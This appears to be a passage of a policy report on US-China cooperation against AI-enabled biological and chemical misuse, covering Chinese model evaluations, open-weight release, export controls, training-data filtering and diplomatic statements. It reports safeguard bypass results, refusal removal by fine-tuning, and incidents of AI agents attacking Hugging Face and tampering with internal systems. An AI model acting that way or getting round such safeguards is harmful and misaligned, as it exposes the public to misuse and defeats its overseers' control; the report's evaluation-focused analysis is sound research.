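The laboratory concluded that no model had crossed a red line. It could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry, and it said that firmer conclusions would require more detailed study. Its rules require stronger safeguards and a controlled release for a model in the yellow zone. But the laboratory cannot impose those rules on DeepSeek or Alibaba, and anyone could already download the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it had tested.

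**The AI-45° Law.** The laboratory says this principle, Zhou's idea that safety should rise as fast as capability, guides its work. Its scoring makes the idea hard to apply to biology. For hazardous knowledge, the researchers calculated a safety score by averaging a model's error rates on two knowledge tests and its refusal rates on two sets of dangerous requests:

Safety score = (error rate 1 + error rate 2 + refusal rate 1 + refusal rate 2) ÷ 4

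For DeepSeek-R1 this is (13.7 + 11.6 + 84.5 + 50.4) ÷ 4, or about 40 out of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets about 53 and Qwen-3-32b about 21. A model that knew everything and refused every dangerous request would get 50, the same as one that knew nothing and refused nothing. Only the first could help an attacker who got around its refusals.

For laboratory procedures, the safety score is the average error rate, so a model can raise its score only by getting worse at biology. No developer would accept that goal, because the same skill helps people make medicines. A useful version of the AI-45° Law would have to measure how well safeguards keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it.

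Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the study in February 2026 with 13 newer models, including Kimi, GLM and GPT-5.2. They added harder tests of cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, self-improvement and self-replication, but did not update the biological and chemical tests. The laboratory's published biological results therefore cover only models from mid-2025 or earlier, which developers have since replaced.

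The laboratory ran its biological and chemical tests with Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute. This choice is encouraging for an international agreement because Chinese and British testers who use the same software can repeat each other's work more easily, even if they disagree about where to draw a red line.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduced a platform that tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and Concordia AI calls it the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Concordia AI created it because developers' reports on their own models are hard to compare and one-off outside tests do not show trends.

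The platform's 2026 findings seem to conflict. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Both can be true, because risk depends on what a model can do as well as on what it refuses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can do 40% of a set of dangerous tasks and agrees to 50% of harmful requests. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 20%, though a real index would need a more complex formula. If its successor can do 90% of the tasks and agrees to 40% of the requests, the risk nearly doubles to 36%, even though the safeguards have improved.

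The new version of the platform, which Concordia AI launched in July, may also explain part of the August rise, because an index can jump when the tests change. The headline figure covers several kinds of risk, so it does not show that biological risk in particular rose severalfold.

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test the August 2026 version of its main model, and Concordia AI published the results in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI says that the two agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings. The testers used the model through its online interface, with and without additional safeguards. They compared it with DeepSeek's April version, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

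In biology, the model did better than human baselines on some tests and might make it easier for people without the relevant knowledge to fix laboratory procedures and interpret DNA and protein sequences. In chemistry, it had extensive knowledge but was not the strongest model tested. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested, though biology and cyberattacks were the main misuse concerns.

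Its safeguards were much better than its predecessor's, but its safety scores still fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when the testers adapted their attacks to the model's responses. Additional safeguards recovered between 18 and 47 points, with the biggest gain in biology. People who use the model through a protected service may therefore face quite strong biological safeguards, while those who run their own copy can leave out the additional safeguards.

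The assessment is the best sign so far that a leading Chinese company takes biological and chemical testing seriously, because DeepSeek paid for a report it could not control, and the report found faults. But the report appeared in late November, about 15 weeks after the date in the model's name. Concordia AI's findings may improve the next model, but there is no public evidence that DeepSeek used them to decide whether to release this one.

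### Foreign tests of Chinese models

In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* by FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, found that the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro failed almost completely in every area tested, including CBRN weapons. FAR.AI probably tested the April version, so this result does not contradict Concordia AI's finding that DeepSeek had substantially improved its safeguards by August.

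Foreign governments have published more about what Chinese models can do, mostly in cyberattacks. CAISI, the US government's testing body, judged in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models in general capability. In July it worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured whether each model could build a complete attack from a known software flaw. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

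The gap had narrowed by the autumn. In September CAISI described Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. The security firm Irregular then tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

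Little can be inferred from these results about biology, where an attacker also needs materials and practical skill. But they show how quickly an ability can spread. Anthropic reported similar abilities in GLM-5.3 only five months after announcing the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. If dangerous biological abilities spread as quickly, governments would have only months to agree on limits after the first model acquires them.

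Chinese critics object to the purpose of the American tests. When the magazine 文化纵横 published a Chinese translation of Remler's *Red Lines* in September 2026, its editors told readers that the report did not represent objective facts. They argued that Americans were using "security threats" to lobby for suppressing China. The day before, the CAC had complained of false test reports.

The suspicion is understandable, especially when an American company tests a competitor, but Chinese testers have found the same basic weakness. Shanghai AI Laboratory recorded low refusal rates for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models in 2025, and Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's safeguards still failed under attack in 2026. A Chinese official can dismiss Remler's conclusions about China's political system and still accept that the safeguards need work.

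American politicians distrust tests for a different reason. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. On this view, a good test result would not prove that a Chinese model was safe. An agreement that relied on tests would need methods that both governments had examined beforehand. Otherwise, either government could reject results it disliked.

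### What Chinese companies have promised

Three Chinese firms have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 international summit in Seoul. In December 2024, 17 firms signed a domestic pledge to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, allow outside oversight and support research on advanced AI safety.

The Seoul text puts more emphasis on deciding in advance which risks would be unacceptable, according to AI Safety in China. This difference is important for biological misuse because a company can keep a promise to test its models without ever saying what result would make it stop. Both sets of promises are voluntary.

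CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, followed up on the domestic pledge by asking the signatories to explain how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used for testing, with a deadline of 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for assessing risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies as examples. This suggests that Chinese officials were willing to borrow from American companies on technical subjects.

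METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies in which companies explain how they will test for severe risks and when they would halt development or release. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, and none was Chinese. Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a similar framework, but the laboratory is a research institute, and China's leading commercial developers have not adopted the framework as their own policy.

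CAICT's tests also leave large gaps in the public record. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation for companies to register models for tests in June and July 2026, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publish results. The listed tests include ones for coding models, smartphones with AI features and automated security agents, but none of those that ChinAI highlights is about biology or chemistry.

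In July 2025 CAICT tested the security of 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. The newsletter cited these tests when it corrected its earlier view that CAICT's published results had narrowed to hallucinations. But CAICT reported most of its results without naming the models, so customers cannot tell which models to avoid and the companies suffer little embarrassment.

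Some companies show signs of change. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had created a new safety department and that Moonshot AI had taken steps to curb the use of Kimi in cyberattacks.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), the company first gave the model only to trusted partners instead of letting everyone download it immediately. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying an open release.

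Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in a similar way that spring, which gave defenders time to find more than 10,000 software flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Li Yan of CICIR saw that decision as a way to preserve American dominance. But a Chinese company took the same approach, which suggests that limiting access can appeal to developers in both countries when they see a clear danger.

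The delay had ended by late October, at most eleven weeks after the announcement, when AsiaOne described the model as openly available. Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got round these safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against protected Claude models. They concluded that Zhipu had released the model "without meaningful safeguards".

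Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so its judgement needs independent confirmation. Both companies' claims could still be accurate, because a developer can screen and monitor requests on its own service but not on copies that other people run. If so, the staged release gave defenders a few weeks' warning but did not protect anyone from misuse of the downloaded model.

The delay is also weak evidence about biology, because a company rather than a regulator chose it and the concern was hacking. If the Concordia AI researcher is right that this was the first such case, no Chinese company had previously publicly cited biological danger as its reason for withholding a model's weights.

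### How Western developers compare

Leading Western companies publish much more about biological testing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that OpenAI had published results on virology, human pathogens and practical laboratory errors, some of them from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group. OpenAI also explained how it had drawn out the model's full abilities and compared it with human experts. Google tested its models for a defined level of CBRN uplift, with a lower threshold as an early warning, much like Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line.

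The number of companies with published safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A published framework lets outsiders see when a company breaks its own rules, but those rules may be lax because each company writes them and can change them.

Western developers have also failed to control their models, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, and in August it raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) adds that the company was making heavy internal use of a model more capable than any it had released. Outsiders had to rely mainly on Anthropic's account of that model,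 whereas anyone can test a Chinese open-weight model after its release.

Western developers therefore lead most clearly in published biological tests and in safeguards on models that they run themselves. Their lead is much less clear in the control of powerful models inside companies. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to point this out if an agreement required only Chinese developers to change.

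### Which warnings have become practice

Testing is the recommendation in the Chinese warnings that has most clearly been put into practice. A state-backed laboratory and an independent organisation have measured biological and chemical risks, and DeepSeek has paid for an outside assessment. This testing appears to be voluntary. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, said in an interview described by ChinAI that China's rules for the most advanced AI do not require regular adversarial testing. The rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on timely reports to the government.

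There is less sign that developers have followed TC260's 2024 advice to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. In Shanghai AI Laboratory's mid-2025 tests, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-32b both scored above 83% on WMDP's biology questions. This evidence is indirect, because WMDP omits the most sensitive material and a developer could remove dangerous documents without lowering the score much. But the Chinese models scored about the same as Western ones, so there is no sign that TC260's advice made them less knowledgeable than their competitors.

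At least one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, has improved its safeguards, and Zhipu has delayed an open release over a danger it could already measure. A Chinese negotiator could now offer common biological tests with some confidence that domestic organisations know how to run them. A promise to withhold a model that failed those tests would be new for Chinese companies and would conflict with the open releases on which several of them have built their business.

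## Openly released models and the limits of restriction

If testers find that an AI model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, a company that runs the model on its own computers can change how it responds and close the accounts of people who keep asking for such help. A company that releases an open-weight model loses this control, because anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. The company cannot see what those people ask or take the copies back.

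Users can also train their copies further. A hospital might do this to adapt a model to medical records, and someone else might do it to weaken the model's refusals.

Open weights are the hardest practical question for any agreement on misuse because their release cannot be reversed. A government that breaks a treaty by building a weapon can later destroy it, but once a government lets a company publish a dangerous model, people everywhere can use it, whether or not their own governments signed the agreement. Restrictions therefore have to take effect before release.

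Open models also limit what restrictions on closed ones can achieve. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that in July 2026 the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. If biology followed the same pattern, a company that let only vetted scientists use a dangerous ability would delay its spread by less than a year.

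In an article on Moonshot's Kimi K3, Semafor judged that China's open models did not yet seem capable of much damage but could be later.

### The Chinese case for open release

Xi Jinping said in July 2026, "We must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing," according to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Some of the arguments for this policy apply much less to biology than to software.

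Chinese arguments for open release often begin with access to AI. A China Daily opinion article, *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), argues that open models keep AI from remaining in the hands of large technology companies. Cheap models matter most to poorer countries, whose support China wants at the United Nations. Access is a good argument against broad limits on open release, but a narrow limit would barely reduce it. A school or small business would lose almost nothing if its model had never learned how to make a virus more dangerous.

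Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, wrote in an internal memo that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers (The Next Web, *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*). Outsiders can test a downloaded model more thoroughly than one they reach through a company's website. But they cannot inspect everything that matters, because developers of open models usually keep their training data private (Hall, 2026, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*).

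Zhipu also presents its models as useful to defenders, saying they have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The argument is strong for software because programmers can repair a flaw soon after someone finds it. But defenders against a new pathogen have to develop, make and distribute a vaccine or drug, and an attacker with the same model would not have to wait for them to finish.

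Openness also protects users against losing access to American products. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed controls on Anthropic's latest models because of their hacking abilities, and later removed them, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). A foreign customer who depends on such a model could suddenly lose it, but a downloaded model keeps working. TC260's latest framework lists the sudden loss of foreign chips, software, tools and services as a risk.

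Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release model weights. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own computers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes official support for open weights as a deliberate response to China's shortage of computing capacity, which leading Chinese AI founders think has left the country about two years behind the United States. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, adds that cheap open models spread quickly through Chinese factories and produce real-world data that American rivals may find hard to match.

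These commercial interests do not all favour openness. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist, cites technicians at Moonshot who said that the research team preferred open release, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models. ByteDance releases some of its models and keeps others closed. A rule against releasing the most dangerous models would therefore hurt some companies much more than others, and some marketing departments might welcome it.

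### The Chinese case for caution

In the same July speech, Xi also asked countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". The two requests conflict more as Chinese models catch up with American ones. When Chinese models were far behind, the conflict was minor because an attacker could get better help elsewhere.

Officials had begun to discuss the problem before Xi spoke. Early that month, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models (CNAS, 2026). The options included barring public release. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post that China might "make the same calculation as the US" once open models carried the cyber and biosecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos. He thought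 this especially likely for open release (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*).

TC260 gave the clearest official statement of the danger in its third framework, where it warned about removable safeguards. It also criticised closed models in the same passage, so an official could quote the passage to support either open release or restriction.

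Concordia AI's September 2026 article *China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?* examines how China weighs the risks and benefits of open release. The two are hard to compare because they come at different times. Companies gain users as soon as they release a model, but the harm might come years later, from a copy that someone else has altered. A ministry that supports industry will see the benefits in its yearly figures, whereas attacks that did not happen will not appear in any figures.

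Cheung and Wang think Beijing is settling on a tiered system. Companies could release basic models freely, the most advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China. If reviewers tested only for political content and hacking, a model with dangerous biological abilities could pass.

On 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's strongest models would probably not remain free to download. Two weeks later, the government proposed new export controls.

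### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Fourteen would be banned and 26 restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country.

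Chinese companies may not export technologies in the banned section, and need a licence to export those in the restricted section. The ministries have not yet adopted the new list, but since 16 October companies have had to register certain transfers in advance. The table shows how this affects the main ways a model can reach foreigners.

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Position in late October 2026 |
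|---|---|
| Offer a model abroad through its own website, app or programming interface | The draft controls would not apply, even if the model contains controlled technology |
| Install a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad | The draft would cover this |
| Publish a model's weights or license it to foreign companies | DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed a registration process for this |
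| Export technology for finding software flaws | The draft would restrict this |
| Export technology for generating malicious code | The draft would ban this |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports the exemption for online services. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to state television explained the exemption again on 22 October, when it announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) describes the two entries on hacking.

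Concordia AI concluded at the end of October that the controls were "not the end of open weight". The registrations support this, because a government that wanted to stop open releases would hardly have let state media announce within a week that two leading developers had completed the paperwork for them. Catherine Thorbecke reached a similar conclusion in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), but added that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply of open models.

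Chinese developers now have to deal with an official body before some of their open releases. This matters for an agreement on misuse because a restriction can still work at that point. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights and that export controls work only at certain chokepoints. If China wanted to require a biological test, it could add one to the registration process without creating a new system.

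The exemption for online services also suits a policy against misuse, although officials seem to have been thinking about technology transfer. A company that serves foreigners from its own computers can still refuse dangerous requests and block users. The draft would add no new controls on this safer way of reaching foreigners, while putting the riskier one under supervision.

The controls are much less clearly aimed at biology. The dangerous abilities named in reports on the AI entries all concern hacking. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) counts five biomedical entries among the 40, but a country may restrict biomedical exports to protect a valuable industry as well as to prevent weapons. The draft shows that China is willing to supervise AI exports for security reasons, but not that officials would hold back a model because of the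 information it contains about pathogens.

### The American debate

Americans use Chinese open models heavily. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026 seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, an American marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the practice in November 2026. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as companies using such models, and accepted that companies chose them because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well.

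The chairs nevertheless called this a security risk and warned that companies would need years to remove the models later. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The government had already ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry objected to the order in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

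These measures might protect American agencies and companies from hidden flaws or foreign pressure. They would do almost nothing about biological misuse, because they don't bind terrorists, who could still download the same models. Even a complete ban on commercial use would leave copies on servers in other countries. American officials who want to keep dangerous biological abilities away from terrorists need Chinese developers to withhold those abilities, which purchasing rules cannot achieve.

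Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes a mixture of purchasing limits, technical measures to stop rivals from copying American models, and support for American open models, rather than a complete ban on Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes a ban and says that its supporters offer little or no evidence of a threat to national security. That criticism is fair for some claims about spying, but it dismisses misuse too readily, since both Chinese and foreign testers have found that the safeguards on Chinese models fail easily.

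The House chairs also wanted the United States to build up its own open models, and Hedlin wants it to make safer ones a national priority. A safe American model could win users from Chinese competitors, but it could not stop a malicious user from choosing the least safe model available. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a similar argument against American restrictions, telling Hall that limits on American developers were unlikely to prevent malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. His argument is sound for a country acting alone, but it is also a reason for the United States and China to cooperate.

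American support for open models could make an agreement fairer, because a limit on releasing powerful weights would then restrict American companies too. If only Chinese companies released such weights, the limit would look like another American attempt to hold those companies back. But the US government might find such a limit hard to impose. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether the Constitution protects weights as speech. Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt an American promise to impose a limit that a court might overturn.

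### Staged release and tested thresholds

Governments have options between complete openness and none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes tiers of release that depend on how safe a developer can show a model to be. A developer might first give a model to vetted partners, then offer it online, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happened.

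Zhipu similarly delayed the release of GLM-5.3, which gave defenders a few weeks to find software flaws. A delay of a few weeks would achieve much less in biology. To be useful, it would have to last until defences such as compulsory screening of DNA orders were ready, and no company controls those defences.

Another option is to test a model first and withhold the weights if it exceeds an agreed limit. Testers of an open model need to know what it could do after people modify it, as well as how it behaves at release. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). That version was still weaker than o3, OpenAI's closed model, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI took these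 results as support for releasing the weights.

Comparing a new model with existing open models is reasonable for one release but risky as a general rule. If every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the danger can eventually pass any limit in small steps. An agreement would also need a fixed limit.

Tests can also be wrong. CNAS warns that an open model that passes a badly set threshold spreads around the world, where malicious people can adapt it for purposes such as biological design. Nobody can recall a released model, so these mistakes accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies want to release ten models a year that are too dangerous to publish, and that testers wrongly clear each one 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Bringing that chance below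 10% would require an error rate of about 1%.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of training

Removing a model's refusals gives a user much less if the model never learned the dangerous material. TC260 has recommended since 2024 that developers exclude sensitive weapons data from training, and scientists from both countries endorsed a similar measure for open models in London in April 2026. Companies can still publish their weights under this approach, which a ban on release would prevent.

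The best evidence that filtering training data works comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing documents on dangerous biological subjects from the data for some of them. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on topics used as a proxy for weapons knowledge, and as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

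The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models given safeguards only after their original training. Earlier safeguards had often failed after a few dozen steps of further training, while the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps.

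But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with a question, for example through a search tool. The models were also far smaller than the leading Chinese ones, which might be able to work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

Anthropic researchers obtained a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material about weapons of mass destruction and retrained a model. Its score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so filtering removed about a third of what the model knew beyond guesswork:

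(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

They found no significant loss in other subjects. The two studies suggest that filtering is worthwhile and takes few resources, but that its success depends heavily on how well developers identify the dangerous documents.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is much cheaper than training a new one. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this "unlearning" and other tamper-resistant designs promising, but reports criticism that they either weaken useful abilities or are too easy to circumvent. For now, filtering the data before training looks like the more durable safeguard, but governments would have to require it before a company spends heavily on training a model with unfiltered data.

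### Separate rules for biological AI models

Filtering is harder for biological AI models because the data that make them dangerous may also make them useful. The makers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, further trained the model on the kind of data its makers had excluded. It regained some of the missing ability, though on one test it did only modestly better than chance.

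The result shows that leaving out data does not permanently protect an open biological model, though it does not show that anyone could design a virus with Evo 2. Someone restoring a chatbot's missing knowledge needs a large collection of suitable text, but many of the sequences left out of a biological model are already in public databases. This is why the London signatories wanted to restrict the most dangerous datasets as well as the models.

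A separate rule could require makers of the riskiest biological models to give access only to verified researchers. This would inconvenience scientists, especially in countries with few recognised institutions, and officials would have to decide who qualified. But it would barely affect the general-purpose models on which DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have built their businesses. The Chinese organisations that endorsed INHR's recommendations in 2025 have already accepted that governments should consider limits on open models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. China could therefore agree to restrict a few specialised models, at a much lower commercial cost than limiting open release in general. General-purpose models would still need their own tests as they become able to do more of the same work.

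## What governments have agreed so far

No agreement between China and the United States limits the information an AI model may provide about pathogens or toxins. But the two governments have signed or announced several statements on AI since 2023, and the wording shows how far they have moved from describing dangers to accepting duties. Whether the words are in writing also matters, because a speaker can easily reinterpret a spoken remark, and the other government may never have accepted it.

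### Bletchley and the later summits

Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The Bletchley Declaration says that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, and that the signatories were especially concerned about such risks in "cybersecurity and biotechnology".

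Both governments accepted in writing a declaration that comes close to addressing biological misuse, since it mentions biotechnology, but it does not mention weapons. The signatories promised to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop policies at home. These promises are so loose that no one could prove a country had broken them.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued a more precise statement, warning of models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The United States signed this statement but China did not, although three Chinese companies have signed the voluntary commitments from the same summit. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a much broader statement that the United States refused to sign.

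China probably did not disagree with the Seoul statement about weapons, because TC260 described nearly the same danger four months later. Its absence from the signatories may have had more to do with who was leading the summits. Even so, the Seoul statement is the clearest intergovernmental description of the misuse, and China, one of the two countries that matter most, did not sign it.

### Geneva, and why the talks stalled

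American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the summaries each government published afterwards. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The talks produced no joint statement, common project or new rule.

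The American delegation complained about the misuse of AI, "including by China". Geopolitechs thinks this referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese delegation objected to American controls on AI chips. Nothing in Geopolitechs' account suggests that either side discussed biological or chemical weapons.

The foreign ministry's department for North America led China's delegation to Geneva. The industry ministry, the science ministry and the state planning commission also took part, as did the CAC, the regulator that can keep a model off the market. McGuire's complaint that China sent diplomats is therefore only partly right.

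The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, according to AI Safety in China. Chinese officials seem to have viewed the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as they had viewed earlier talks on climate change, while the White House and the State Department treated them as specialised work on security and technology. The argument over chips gave China a grievance to raise at any further meeting.

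Most of the American interest then disappeared when Trump returned to office in January 2025. His return explains the second year of silence better than the preceding eight months, when Biden was still president and his officials wanted to talk.

### The nuclear understanding of November 2024

Biden and Xi agreed on one point in those eight months, when they met in Lima in November 2024 during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Geopolitechs, the White House reported afterwards that both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China included the same point in its own written summary, but the leaders did not sign a joint document. The understanding does not cover biological or chemical misuse.

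Geopolitechs considers this the first time the leaders of both countries formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing the statement. If that is right, talks that seemed to achieve nothing helped prepare a sentence that the leaders adopted six months later, so it would be too early to dismiss the vague texts of 2026.

### The American and Chinese accounts of 2026

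Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and their economic officials discussed AI a few days before the second meeting. The table shows what each government made public about AI.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Spoken. Bessent described a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models" | Spoken, at a press briefing. The leaders had constructive discussions and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI |
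| New York, 20 September | Spoken. The United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security | Written and spoken. The two teams held their "first dialogue" on AI |
| Washington, 24 September | Written. A dialogue on "risks and benefits", and a channel for "SI incidents" | Written. The same dialogue and channel, but for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Spoken. The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and on human involvement in military decisions | Written. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control |

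None of these passages mentions biological or chemical weapons.

Bessent's remarks during and after the Beijing summit came closest to the subject. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that during the summit he spoke of keeping "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Afterwards he called the planned "AI protocols" one of the meeting's three most important achievements. He expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began about eighteen weeks later.

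He did not say what he feared these actors would do. The most prominent recent event was the release of Anthropic's Mythos, whose main danger was hacking. Lizzi C. Lee argued in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Mythos had given China its own reason to want a protocol. That reason had at least as much to do with American companies as with terrorists, because Chinese officials worried that these companies might build powerful hacking tools, refuse China access to them and leave Chinese networks exposed.

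The Chinese announcement did not mention non-state actors. Bessent's aim, if taken literally, would also be awkward for China because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Chinese officials could much more easily accept a rule about particular dangerous abilities than a rule about who may hold a powerful model.

Trump told Fox News that guardrails "could be" possible but were hard for competitors to agree on. The White House summarised the summit on 17 May in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Two days later, when the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the new dialogue, Geopolitechs noted that the White House had not yet formally announced it.

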